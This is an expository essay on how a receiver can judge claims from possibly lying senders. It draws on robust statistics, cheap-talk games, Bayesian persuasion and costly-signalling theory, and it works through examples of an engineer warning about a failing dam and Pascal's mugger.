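*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender who also designs the report. For example, a head of state who wants a firm to invest commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. With some probability the bank is independent and carries out the report as announced. Otherwise she chooses the message herself. She would choose the one that benefits her most, so no official message can be worth more to her than that one. The calculation therefore again involves a cap on how much a message can be worth to the sender.

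The firm starts with a 50 per cent credence that the economy is good and makes a large investment only at 75 per cent or above. If the bank is independent two times in three, a report that always reveals the truth when the bank is independent makes good news exactly 75 per cent credible. If the bank is even slightly less independent, no report can produce a large investment, and the average investment drops from 4/3 to 1. Yet the firm does better with this bank than with a fully independent one, because a leader whose word is in doubt has to commission a more informative report, whereas a mugger who just names a number does not provide one.

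### When nobody knows how many liars there are

All these calculations need a value for ε, the share of reports that come from liars, and it may not be possible to get one from the reports themselves. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that ε cannot be estimated when the contaminating distribution is unspecified. Some liars may say exactly what honest people would say, which makes them impossible to count.

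If the receiver is unsure of ε but can put probabilities on its possible values, she can use the average as her chance that a single report comes from a liar. Suppose she thinks 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely. Her chance of facing a liar is then about 5 per cent, and with a Pareto exponent of 2 her cap is about 4.3. The cap would be 32 if she were sure that ε was 0.1 per cent and 3 if she were sure it was 10 per cent, so even a moderate suspicion that liars are common should lower her estimates a lot.

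If she can't put probabilities on ε, she can keep a set of priors and choose the act whose worst expected result is best. For a decision about whether to pay, that means assuming 10 per cent liars and using a cap of 3. The answer depends on which priors she includes, and if she allows for the possibility that everyone is lying, she will never pay anyone.

Koenker and Gu also use a set of priors, but their statistician trusts the measurements, apart from normal errors, and doubts his prior. He considers every prior of the form (1 − ε)G₀ + εH, where G₀ is his initial prior and H can be any prior. As Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1952, he limits his average squared error at every true value, then minimizes its average under G₀. In one example, G₀ says the true value is either −2 or 2. If he relies on G₀ completely and it is wrong, his average squared error can be unlimited. Setting ε to 0.2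 limits it to about 1.67, compared with 1 for taking every measurement at face value.

This kind of caution would be dangerous with a mugger. If G₀ puts the true value at zero, the version of the method based on Huber's work ignores small measurements but reduces large ones only by a constant. Someone who was sure that nothing was at stake, but allowed for a mistake in her prior, would therefore believe almost all of an enormous report. If she were guarding against liars instead, she would discount it. So before she can "assume the worst", she has to decide whether she has more reason to doubt her prior or the source.

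For a true-or-false claim, the counterpart of the belief cap is a limit on the likelihood ratio. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives tests that clip this ratio between a lower and an upper threshold. For the woman shown a hospital letter, the upper threshold would depend on how common forgeries are.

Ignorance of ε does more harm to a receiver's certainty than to her best guess. A confidence interval is a range built to contain the true value with a stated frequency, such as 95 per cent of the time. When ε is known, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) gives the shortest possible length, for normal observations with a standard deviation of 1, as roughly 1/√n + ε. When it is unknown, according to *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025), the best length is of order

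1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

With 10,000 reports and 1 per cent contamination, the two formulas give 0.02 and about 0.8, ignoring constant factors. A million reports would reduce the second figure only to about 0.7. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026), which extends the problem to many quantities at once, explains that the interval has to remain valid under contamination even if the data contain no outliers. The interval therefore can't be narrowed just because the reports look honest, even when they all are.

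*Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies weaker adversaries, who can shift the value behind an observation but can't control the random measurement error added to it. Not knowing ε still makes confidence intervals longer, though it doesn't slow the rate at which the best estimate improves. If the size of the measurement error is also unknown, no valid interval based on n observations can shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving this minimum length takes 256 times as many observations.

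### When most reports are false

The truth can sometimes be recovered even when a large majority of reports are false. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers data in which one quantity depends linearly on others and most of the errors come from an arbitrary distribution. Estimates can still approach the true line as data accumulate, even when ε, the contaminated fraction, is close to 1. The contamination here is "oblivious", meaning that it doesn't depend on the quantities used to make the prediction, so even extreme bad data don't line up along a different line.

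Liars who can coordinate are a much harder problem. Suppose 100 people estimate how many are at risk below the dam, and only ten of them are honest. The true number is 100, and the honest estimates cluster around it. The 90 liars form nine groups of ten, whose estimates cluster in the same way around 200, 300 and so on up to 1,000. If the true number had been 700, the honest ten would have clustered around 700, and the liars could have formed the other nine groups, including the one around 100. The receiver would have heard the same 100 reports. Any method that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

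No statistical method can single out the right answer when adversaries can imitate the honest minority closely enough. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that if a share γ of the data is honest, there can be 1/γ widely separated clusters, any of which might be the true one. A prior can favour some clusters over others, but adversaries who know the prior can create clusters that are plausible under it.

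Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant responded with a weaker goal, called list-decodable learning, in which the method returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. For the valley, the list would contain the ten cluster centres. The list is useful if the receiver can find an action that works reasonably well for every answer on it, such as moving everyone out of the valley while the engineers inspect the dam.

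We can then use a small amount of trusted data to pick an answer from the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough lists, which made the final choice rough too, and shows that allowing a longer list can improve accuracy. In the valley, ten guesses are already close enough that one surveyor known to be honest can settle the matter by counting the houses.

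## What can unsupported words convey when the sender gains from exaggerating?

The belief cap depends on honest senders, who report the true stake even when they could gain by lying. Suppose instead that every sender says whatever will get the response he wants. Economists call his words cheap talk if he gives up nothing by saying them, they bind nobody, and nobody can check them. The stranger's claim about 1,000 lives is cheap talk, and so is the engineer's warning if the mayor of the valley has to act before anyone can inspect the dam.

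A self-interested sender may still give the receiver some information if both want nearly the same response. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much the sender can convey.

### Three messages for a thousand numbers

Suppose 1,000 people live below the dam, and the number in danger tonight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. Only the engineer knows the number. The mayor wants to move exactly that many people out. The engineer wants her to move 50 more, perhaps because people will blame him for deaths but not for an unnecessary evacuation. Each of them measures the harm of a wrong response by the square of the difference between the number moved and the number they wanted moved. The sender's bias, b, is the gap of 50 people, or 1/20 as a fraction of the 1,000.

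The engineer can't be relied on to give the true number. If the mayor believed every figure, he would add 50 to the truth, and if she learned to subtract 50, he would add 100. Crawford and Sobel therefore look for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. They show that every equilibrium has the same form. The sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and published a correct version, so the theorem stands.)

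When the mayor learns the interval, her best response is to move the number of people at its midpoint. If the true number lies exactly on a boundary between two intervals, the engineer must like the two responses equally, or he would move the boundary. He wants 50 more than the boundary, so the two midpoints must be equally far from that point. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one has length M, this means

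L/2 + 50 = M/2 − 50

so M = L + 200. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

Three intervals of lengths L, L + 200 and L + 400 add up to 1,000 if L is about 133. The boundaries are then at 133 and 467, or 0.133 and 0.467 of the valley.

| Number in danger | Number the mayor moves |
|---|---|
| 0 to 133 | 67 |
| 133 to 467 | 300 |
| 467 to 1,000 | 733 |

There is no room for a fourth interval, because even if the lowest had almost no length, the others would need lengths of 200, 400 and 600. The general rule in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) is that the most informative equilibrium has N intervals when the bias is at least 1/(2N(N + 1)) but below 1/(2N(N − 1)). For three intervals, the bias must be between 1/24 and 1/12. With a bias of 1/4 or more, the engineer can convey nothing.

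The engineer's report is vaguest when he claims the greatest danger. When he reports a small danger, the mayor can narrow it to a range of 133 people, compared with 533 when he reports a large one. He gains by overstating a small danger, so she can trust him more when he says the danger is small.

Cheap talk works better when the possible answers are far apart. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) uses an example with four possible states, which in the valley would be 0, 250, 500 or 750 people in danger. An engineer with a bias of 50 would tell the exact truth, because overstating by one step would get 200 more people moved than he wants, while the truth gets only 50 fewer. With Wolitzky's bias of 3/16, or about 188 people, the engineer would overstate.

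### Exaggeration without deception

These equilibria don't determine the words the engineer uses. He might say that all 1,000 people are in danger whenever more than 467 are. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that nearly all senders who did this would be lying in the ordinary sense. But the mayor knows how he behaves, so she takes "1,000" to mean "more than 467" and moves 733 people.

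In every equilibrium she moves 500 people on average, which is also the average number in danger. The engineer's exaggeration therefore doesn't raise her average response. It only makes her less well informed, which leaves them both worse off. Her typical error (the root of the average squared error) is about 126 people. His, measured against the number he wants moved, is about 136. If he could commit to telling the truth, her error would be zero and his would be 50. All this assumes that she knows his bias, because he could mislead her if she thought he had none.

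The mayor might also ignore the engineer completely. In a babbling equilibrium, his words have no connection with the danger, and she moves 500 people whatever he says. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because his words carry no information and she wouldn't respond if they did. A babbling equilibrium always exists. According to Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007), there is also an equilibrium for each number of intervals from one up to the maximum.

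With a bias of 1/20, the mayor's typical error is therefore 289 people with babbling, 153 with two intervals and 126 with three. Crawford and Sobel expected people to settle on the most informative equilibrium, which both sides prefer before the sender learns the truth. Wolitzky describes a supporting argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that a sender who is known to exaggerate should be able to confess credibly that his number is the lowest possible. Suppose the engineer knows that nobody is in danger, and so wants 50 people moved. If he confesses, the mayor moves nobody, which is 50 too few for the engineer. The mayor would move 450 too many with babbling and 150 too many with two intervals, so in those equilibria the engineer would rather confess. With three intervals the mayor moves 67 people, only 17 too many, so this is the only one of the three equilibria in which the engineer has no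 reason to confess.

### When the sender wants the money regardless

The engineer doesn't want 1,000 people moved if only 100 are in danger, but the stranger wants his $100 whether or not any lives depend on it. Because his preferences don't vary with the truth, he would always send whichever message brought the best response. *Robust Communication* (2025) notes that such a sender must be indifferent among all the messages he uses in equilibrium. If the receiver's response is a single quantity that rises with her estimate of the stake, then all those messages must lead her to the same estimate. This is a "babbling" equilibrium, in which she learns nothing about the size of the stake from what he says.

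A sender who gains from exaggerating also cannot talk a reluctant receiver into a yes-or-no payment. Suppose a stranger asks a woman for money to save lives. Before he names a number, she expects paying to save 0.02 lives, and she will pay only if she expects it to save at least 0.1. He will send only messages that give him the best available chance of being paid. If that chance is above zero, every message he sends must raise her estimate to at least 0.1. But her estimates after each message, weighted by how often she would hear it, must average 0.02, so they cannot all be that high, and she never pays. The result would change if some senders were honest, because a liar could then gain by imitating their reports.

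A sender who gains from exaggerating can still convey something when there is more than one issue to discuss. Wolitzky explains a model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a salesman has two goods and the customer will buy at most one. Each good's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The salesman earns the same from either good, so he has no reason to lie about which is better. If he tells her which is better, she buys with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if he says nothing, and both of them gain.

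The argument extends to salesmen who prefer to sell one of the goods. The possible pairs of values can be drawn as points in a square, with a line through the middle. The salesman reports which side of the line the true pair lies on. If he does better by naming one side, rotating the line gradually through 180 degrees swaps the sides and reverses the sign of his advantage. At some angle in between, his advantage must be zero, so he is willing to tell the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that, with two or more dimensions, some informative comparison exists for any continuous sender preferences that don't depend on the truth, provided the receiver's response equals her expected values.

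A fundraiser could tell a donor in this way which of two villages needs her money more. If each village's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the donor would raise her estimate for one village from 1/2 to 2/3 and lower the other to 1/3. She may then give more readily, since one village now seems needier than either did before. But her estimates still add up to 1, so the fundraiser can't use this comparison to convince her that both villages are desperate. The comparison helps a donor choosing where to give more than it helps one who doubts that there is an emergency.

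Lipnowski and Ravid show that a sender with fixed motives can sometimes convey information about a single issue if the receiver's responses are partly random. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is right. The think tank values the first reform at 1, the second at 2 and the status quo at 0, whichever reform is right. The lawmaker initially thinks each reform is equally likely to be right and will adopt one only if she is at least 75 per cent sure of it, so without useful advice she keeps the status quo.

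In one informative equilibrium, the think tank always recommends the second reform when it is right, and also recommends it a third of the time when the first is right. A recommendation of the first reform is therefore always correct, and the lawmaker adopts it. A recommendation of the second is correct exactly 75 per cent of the time, which leaves her indifferent about following it, and she adopts it half the time. Either recommendation is then worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. The lawmaker benefits whenever the think tank recommends the first reform, but the advice stays informative only if she rejects the second, the think tank's favourite, half the time it is recommended.

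This balance can fail if the think tank's preferences vary slightly with the truth, as Steg, Garashli and colleagues (2023) show in *Robust equilibria in binary cheap-talk games*. In the original example, the think tank can get any average payoff from 0 to 1 in some equilibrium, but only the two extremes are robust to such variations. The equilibrium worth 1 survives only some of them, whereas babbling survives them all. Steg and colleagues also report Diehl and Kuzmics's result that, in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, no equilibrium that influences the receiver is robust to her being unsure of the sender's preferences. A donor who suspects that the fundraiser has family in one of the villages may therefore learn nothing from his comparison.

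A sender who needs to persuade only part of his audience can also be believed if he lies only to that part. In Salcedo (2019), *Persuading part of an audience*, a politician needs half the votes plus one and can speak to each voter privately. Suppose voters think there is a 40 per cent chance that she is the better candidate, and will vote for her if they come to think it is above 50 per cent. She tells everyone she is better if it is true, and otherwise tells only a random bare majority, admitting the truth to the rest. In a large electorate, a voter is then about twice as likely to hear that she is better when it is true as when it is false. Hearing it raises his estimate to about 57 per cent, so she always wins.

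A sender who needs a smaller share of the recipients can be more believable. In the same kind of equilibrium, a sender who needs one person in 200 can send a message with a likelihood ratio of 200, which is above the 100 that the woman with $100 would require under the leverage penalty. But the sender has to tell the truth to everyone he doesn't need, and he will do that only if he is indifferent to their response. Someone who would take $100 from every person on his mailing list has no reason to admit to any of them that the emergency is false.

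### Stakes without an upper limit

The valley has only 1,000 people, so even the vaguest message can't leave the mayor's estimate off by more than a few hundred. Many claims about stakes have no such limit on the error. Ambrus and Zhao (2023), in *Cheap talk with extreme states*, keep the sender's bias constant but let the state take any value. In equilibrium, the sender still reveals only which interval the state falls in. If the distribution of states has thin tails, the number of possible intervals has no limit, although a larger bias still makes the middle ones wider. If the tails are heavy, the number is always limited. As the tails become heavier, the receiver's expected payoff falls towards minus infinity, however small the bias.

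Stakes measured in lives can't go below zero, so they are unbounded in only one direction. For a class of thin-tailed distributions and a constant bias, *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (2020) shows that any number of intervals is possible if the state is unbounded in both directions. If the state is unbounded in only one direction, the number of intervals is limited for only one direction of bias. A calculation with an exponential distribution shows that this limit applies to a sender who exaggerates.

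Suppose the number of people in danger has an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, and the engineer wants the mayor to move five more people than are in danger. In this distribution, the cases above any given number exceed it by 100 on average. At each boundary between two messages, the average case in the interval below has to be 10 people closer to the boundary than the average case in the interval above. The average case below the highest boundary is therefore 90 people away from it. This distance shrinks by more than 10 at each lower boundary, to about 46, 25, 11 and 0.6, so a sixth boundary is impossible. With five boundaries, the engineer can send at most six different messages. The highest means "more than about 296", and the mayor responds by moving 396 people.

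With a Pareto distribution that has the same mean and an exponent of 3, the same bias allows only four messages. The highest means "more than about 370". Numbers above this boundary have a standard deviation of about 320, compared with 100 in the exponential case. If the boundary stays fixed, this standard deviation grows without limit as the exponent falls towards 2, so the mayor may order far too small an evacuation in response to the message.

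How bad this is depends partly on how she measures her losses. Under a squared loss, one error of 10,000 people counts as much as 10,000 errors of 100. If her loss were instead proportional to the number of people she was wrong by, her expected loss would still be finite with an exponent of 2. Ambrus and Zhao's result is therefore more worrying for someone who thinks the harm of a mistake grows faster than its size.

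The mayor could instead let the engineer decide. He would always move five people too many, however heavy the tail. In the original valley, he would always be off by 50 people, while she is typically off by 126 when she relies on his messages. *Communication in the shadow of catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2024) cites Dessein's 2002 finding that, in Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver prefers to delegate whenever the sender's words could influence her at all.

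Deimen and Szalay's own model instead assumes that the sender and receiver agree on what to do if conditions are exactly as expected, and disagree more the further conditions depart from that. Changing her plans burdens the receiver, and larger changes burden her more, so she wants a smaller response to extreme conditions while the sender wants a full one. If conditions can exceed expectations by any amount, their disagreement can grow without limit.

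One of Deimen and Szalay's examples is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a well blew out in 2010. Experts had suggested significant changes to the drilling procedures, which would have meant using 16 of the devices that centre the pipe in the well. The changes would have taken BP time and money, and the company used six. They don't claim that their model adequately describes the disaster, but the example illustrates how experts who want the right response can sound alarmist to someone who has to pay for it.

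Scaling up all departures from the expected state by the same factor makes both communication and delegation worse in this model, without changing which is better. But if extreme states become relatively more common, communication becomes less valuable relative to delegation. For example, there is more communication when the state is normally distributed than when it follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Deimen and Szalay reached the opposite conclusion in a 2019 model, where communication was better than delegation despite heavy tails. The sender in that model chose what to find out about several issues, so the ranking depends on more than the tails.

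In both the constant-bias model and Deimen and Szalay's, letting the sender decide is attractive because the sender cares about getting the response right. The stranger doesn't care about that, and if the woman let him decide whether she should pay him, she would lose $100 every time.

### A sender who may know nothing

The engineer has at least measured something, but a person who raises an alarm may have no information and say whatever produces the response he likes. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds such a sender to Crawford and Sobel's model and mainly covers equilibria with two messages, "low" and "high". Its title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying. In the valley example, if the sender is certainly informed and has a bias of 50 people, the boundary between the two messages is at 400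 people. The mayor moves 200 people after "low" and 700 after "high".

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the sender knows nothing and wants as many people moved as possible. Such a sender always says "high", so the mayor discounts the message and moves only 563 people when she hears it. An informed engineer finds that response less excessive, so he starts saying "high" when more than 309 people are in danger. This makes the message even vaguer, and Srivastava and colleagues show that both the mayor and the informed engineer are worse off on average.

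Ignorant senders who want a small response can instead reduce the mayor's error. Suppose the engineer's bias is 200, which puts the boundary at 100 if the mayor knows he is informed. He says "high" so often that her typical error is 247 people. If one sender in ten knows nothing and always says "low", she responds more strongly to "low", and the informed engineer becomes willing to use it for dangers up to 227. The two messages now divide the range more evenly, and her typical error falls to 232. With a bias of only 50, however, the same ignorant senders would make her worse off. She therefore has to know both how common ignorant senders are and which response they favour. When the appeal is for money, most of them probably favour a large response.

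### What people do in the laboratory

All these results assume that people behave as they would in equilibrium. Experimenters have tested this assumption with small sums of money. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle in which sender and receiver had the same interests but no common language. The experimenters randomly paired six senders with six receivers in each of 20 rounds. The sender saw which of two equally likely states was true, then sent the message A or B. If the receiver then chose the right action, sender and receiver each had a 70 per cent chance of winning a dollar, and otherwise neither had any chance.

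In the first round, 48 per cent of the pairs succeeded, about as many as would have by guessing. This rose to 74 per cent in the tenth round and 95 per cent in the last. The players could see how senders across the group had used A and B in earlier rounds, which helped them settle on meanings. In a later experiment by Bruner and colleagues, players saw only the results of their own pair, and about 80 per cent succeeded after 60 rounds. With three states instead of two, only three sessions out of ten reached full communication. People with shared interests therefore usually get past babbling, although it may take them a long time.

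More surprisingly, people also communicate when theory predicts they can't. Blume and colleagues call "over-communication" a persistent theme of experiments with one sender and one receiver. Senders reveal more of the truth than the equilibrium predicts, and receivers rely more on the senders' messages.

They illustrate the incentives with a game that can be read as a choice about an emergency, which is equally likely to be real or false. The receiver can respond fully, do nothing or take a cautious middle course. She earns 3 if she responds fully to a real emergency or does nothing about a false one, 0 if she does the reverse, and 2 for the middle course in either case. The sender also earns 2 from the middle course in either case. If the emergency is real, he earns 3 from a full response and 0 if she does nothing. If it is false, he earns 1 from a full response and −1 if she does nothing.

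In equilibrium, the receiver always takes the middle course. If senders with real emergencies identified themselves, the receiver would know that the other senders had none, and those others would rather imitate them for a payoff of 1 than accept −1. But when Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle ran a laboratory game with the same incentives, senders in the position of having a real emergency did identify themselves successfully, and this pattern was remarkably stable.

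The result is less relevant to muggers than it might seem, because a mugger does best when his victim believes him completely. In this game, a sender whose emergency isn't real does best when the receiver is unsure and takes the middle course, and he imitates the other senders only to avoid exposure.

In theory, an unreliable channel could also make communication possible in this game. Suppose a sender with a real emergency releases a messenger pigeon that arrives only half the time, and other senders release none. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver puts the chance of a real emergency at one in three, which makes the middle course as good for her as doing nothing. If she takes the middle course, senders without an emergency are no longer exposed by their silence, so they don't need to imitate those who have one. Blume and colleagues doubt that an experiment would show much benefit from the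 pigeon, because people already communicate so well without it.

Over-communication may occur because some people don't reason as far as an equilibrium requires. Some receivers may take messages literally, and some senders may expect them to. According to Blume and colleagues, such models have had considerable success in explaining the data, including in work by Cai and Wang. If these models are right, a sender who exaggerates fools some listeners. The mayor's average response then need not match the average danger, and the engineer could gain by claiming that all 1,000 people will drown.

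## When does a cost make a high-stakes claim credible?

When a warning is free, the engineer can claim that 1,000 people will drown as easily as he can claim that 100 will. Suppose the mayor instead charges $100 to anyone who asks her to clear the valley, and keeps the money whatever happens to the dam. A prankster who values watching an evacuation at $50 won't pay. A burglar who expects to steal $500 worth of goods from the empty houses will, because he still expects to gain $400. An engineer who has found a crack will pay if saving his neighbours is worth more than $100 to him.

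A costly signal is an act whose cost makes it worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. The fee works as a costly signal against pranksters and fails against burglars. If a dishonest sender gains D from the response he wants, and an honest sender gains H, then a cost of c separates them when

D < c < H

A cost c that falls equally on liars and honest senders can separate them only if it is above D, the liar's gain from being believed, and below H, the honest sender's gain. When D is larger than H, no such cost exists.

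This condition doesn't depend on the number of lives claimed. Whether the prankster says that 100 people will drown or 3^^^^3, he gets the same evacuation, which is worth only $50 to him. So the fee, unlike the receiver's doubt in earlier sections, doesn't have to grow with the claim. It only has to exceed what a liar could gain by deceiving her. Yudkowsky's mugger wanted five dollars, so a six-dollar fee would have made lying unprofitable.

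A larger claim does matter if it brings a larger response. Suppose the mayor empties as many houses as the caller says are in danger, and a burglar can steal $5 worth of goods from each. A $100 fee would stop him from naming ten houses, which would gain him only $50, but not from naming 100, which would gain him $500. To deter him however many houses he names, she would have to charge more than $5 a house.

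### Who still pays

Suppose the mayor would receive 1,000 alarms if raising one were free. Ten would be true, 40 would come from people who sincerely but wrongly believe the dam is failing, 90 would come from burglars and 860 from pranksters. The table shows what happens if every sincere caller can afford the fee and thinks the warning is worth it.

| Fee | True alarms | Sincere mistakes | Burglars | Pranksters | Chance that an alarm is true |
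|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 40 | 90 | 860 | 1% |
| $100 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 0 | 7% |
| $600 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Raising the fee further wouldn't help, because people who are sincerely wrong pay as readily as people who are right. This limit matters most for extraordinary claims. If someone burns $1,000 for the chance to ask Pascal for his wallet, he evidently isn't after the money, but he is much more likely to be deluded than to have magic powers.

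The fee also shuts out honest people who are poor. If half the sincere callers can't afford $600, the mayor receives five true alarms and 20 mistaken ones. Five real dangers go unreported, and she may not notice, because the chance that an alarm is true is still 20 per cent.

To deter a liar who wants the woman's $100, the signal has to cost the stranger more than $100. But if he can burn that much money, he could spend it on saving the 1,000 lives himself and wouldn't need hers. Burning money makes more sense when the receiver controls something the sender can't buy, such as an evacuation order. Otherwise the stranger has to give up something he couldn't use for the emergency, such as a week spent standing outside her door.

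### Sir Philip Sidney's water

Biologists face the same problem when an animal signals that it needs help. John Maynard Smith based a model on Sir Philip Sidney, a sixteenth-century statesman who was wounded at the Battle of Zutphen and gave his water to a comrade, saying the man's need was greater. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997), Bergstrom and Lachmann set out the model's payoffs, which can be read as chances of survival.

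| | Soldier gets the water | Sidney keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Needy soldier | 1 | 1 − a |
| Healthy soldier | 1 | 1 − b |
| Sidney | 1 − d | 1 |

Because a is larger than b, a needy soldier gains more from the water than one who is not. Only the soldier knows whether he is needy, and he can send a signal that lowers his own chance of survival by c. The two men are relatives, so each counts the other's survival as worth a fraction r of his own.

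If a healthy soldier gets the water by lying, he gains b himself and loses rd through the harm to Sidney, so the lie is worth b − rd to him. A needy soldier gains a − rd. An honest signal therefore requires

b − rd < c < a − rd

which is the separating condition again. Sidney must also want to help a needy soldier but not a healthy one, so d has to lie between rb and ra.

To be believable, a signal must cost at least as much as a healthy soldier would gain by lying. Bergstrom and Lachmann point out that this minimum doesn't depend on how many soldiers are healthy, so needy soldiers must bear it even if only one soldier in a thousand is a potential liar. The signal's benefit does depend on that proportion, so the cost of signalling can exceed the benefit.

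For example, suppose half the soldiers are needy and have a 10 per cent chance of surviving without water, while the healthy ones have a 50 per cent chance. Sidney's chance without water is 70 per cent, r is 0.5, and the signal costs 0.36, just above the minimum of 0.35. With honest signalling, the soldier survives 57 per cent of the time on average and Sidney 85 per cent. If Sidney gives the water to every soldier, signal or not, the soldier always survives and Sidney survives 70 per cent of the time. Counting each man's interest in the other, both do better without signalling: the soldier's total rises from 0.995 to 1.35, and Sidney's from 1.135 to 1.2. Yet if everyone expects signals, neither gains by changing his behaviour alone.

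Bergstrom and Lachmann find the same thing in a version by Johnstone and Grafen in which each player's chance of surviving without the resource can be anything from 0 to 1. Both players are worse off with costly signals than with guesswork whenever r is below about 0.816, which covers most biologically plausible cases. But if Sidney would keep the water without a signal, the soldier always prefers honest signalling, although Sidney may not. A mayor who can move people cheaply and hears few false alarms would still do better to answer every alarm than to require that alarms be costly to send.

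A signal can carry some information even when its cost is too low to keep everyone honest. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) describes a "hybrid" equilibrium in which some healthy senders lie and the receiver responds only some of the time. Suppose one soldier in ten is needy and the signal costs 0.1, with the other figures as before. In equilibrium, a third of the healthy soldiers signal, so a signal raises the chance of real need from 10 to 25 per cent. Sidney gives up his water in response to two in seven signals, which leaves healthy soldiers indifferent between lying and not signalling.

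Kane and Zollman simulated evolution in 1,000 randomly chosen games of each kind, starting each game from 1,000 random populations. Partly honest signalling evolved much more often than fully honest signalling, and they conclude that the same holds when a population has both a low-cost and a high-cost signal. Natural populations don't start from random mixtures of strategies, so these frequencies are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a receiver should expect a moderately costly signal to come from a mixture of honest and dishonest senders.

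### Hungry chicks

The best-known application is to nestlings begging for food. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a model by the biologist Charles Godfray in which the cost of begging rises with its intensity and is the same for hungry and well-fed chicks. Hungry chicks beg harder because they gain more from extra food. A chick that begs too hard may waste energy it needs for growth, attract predators, or take food from siblings that share its genes.

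The evidence for the first of these costs is mixed. Some experiments found that chicks grew more slowly if they had to beg more, and others found no effect, even in the same species. Studies of five species found weaker immune responses in chicks that had to beg more, but the researchers had also disturbed those chicks for longer, and the stress may have been responsible.

Parejo-Pulido and colleagues tried to remove this problem with 58 spotless starling chicks, two from each of 29 nests. Both chicks in a pair heard the same recorded feeding call and received the same amount of food. One was fed as soon as it opened its beak, while the other was kept begging for 30 seconds longer each time. After two days of hourly sessions, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in any of 14 physiological markers.

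The experiment lasted only two days and used few birds, so it could have missed a small effect. It also couldn't measure harm from predators or hungry siblings. But the chicks that begged longer were no hungrier than their nestmates, so they were like chicks exaggerating their hunger. If exaggerating doesn't harm a chick's body, something other than physical harm must keep begging honest.

### Does honesty have to be expensive?

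The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animals' signals are reliable because they are costly. According to this "handicap principle", a peacock shows his quality by surviving with a wasteful tail. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, argue that biologists should abandon the principle, because honest signals may cost nothing as long as cheating costs more than it brings in.

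Suppose a display wins a male mates worth 3 units, and costs a strong male 1 unit and a weak male 5. Weak males don't display, because they would lose 2 units. If displaying cost the strong male nothing, or even benefited him apart from the mates, weak males would still have no reason to copy him. Számadó and colleagues say this is how Alan Grafen's 1990 model works, although Grafen and most later biologists took it as proof of the handicap principle. In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom construct honest equilibria with cost-free signals for both Grafen's game and Godfray's. *One problem, too many solutions* finds infinitely many honest equilibria in Godfray's model, including some in which signalling has a negative cost for certain signallers.

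The critics are right about the logic, but their point doesn't help when a signal costs everyone the same. The needy soldier can't prove his need with a signal that is also free for a healthy soldier. *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 1998) shows that relatives in the Sidney game can still communicate through free signals, and that everyone may be better off than with costly ones. But *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives* finds these free signals relatively uninformative, especially between distant relatives. The engineer's free messages were vague for a similar reason.

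It is also hard to show that cost is what makes a signal honest, since a costly signal can be honest for other reasons. *Explaining costly religious practices* reviews the human evidence and cites several studies in which people think better of those who make costly donations or observe dietary taboos. Only one of the studies it cites found that the people who sent the signal deserved this trust, by showing that frequent synagogue-goers cooperated more in an economic game. Even that doesn't establish that less cooperative people stay away because attendance would cost them more than they would gain.

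### Burning money

Economists say a sender burns money when he destroys his own wealth to prove a point. Doing so costs him the same whether or not he is telling the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) reports that Austen-Smith and Banks showed in 2000 that burning money can make a sender in Crawford and Sobel's model reveal everything he knows, provided he can burn enough.

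Suppose the engineer again wants 50 more people moved than are in danger. If he adds one person to a true report and the mayor believes him, his shortfall drops from 50 to 49, and his harm, which is the square of the shortfall, drops from 2,500 to about 2,400. To keep him from exaggerating, each person he reports must cost him 100, so he has to burn 50,000 to report that 500 people are in danger.

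The mayor then always moves exactly the right number of people, whereas with free messages her typical error was 126. But the engineer's average loss, including the money he burns, is as great as if the mayor missed his preferred number by 229 people every time, up from 136 with free messages. He would rather be vague. In these units, he loses more from being precise than the mayor gains, so burning money, like the soldier's signal, can make a claim honest and still do more harm than good.

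### Deposits and fines

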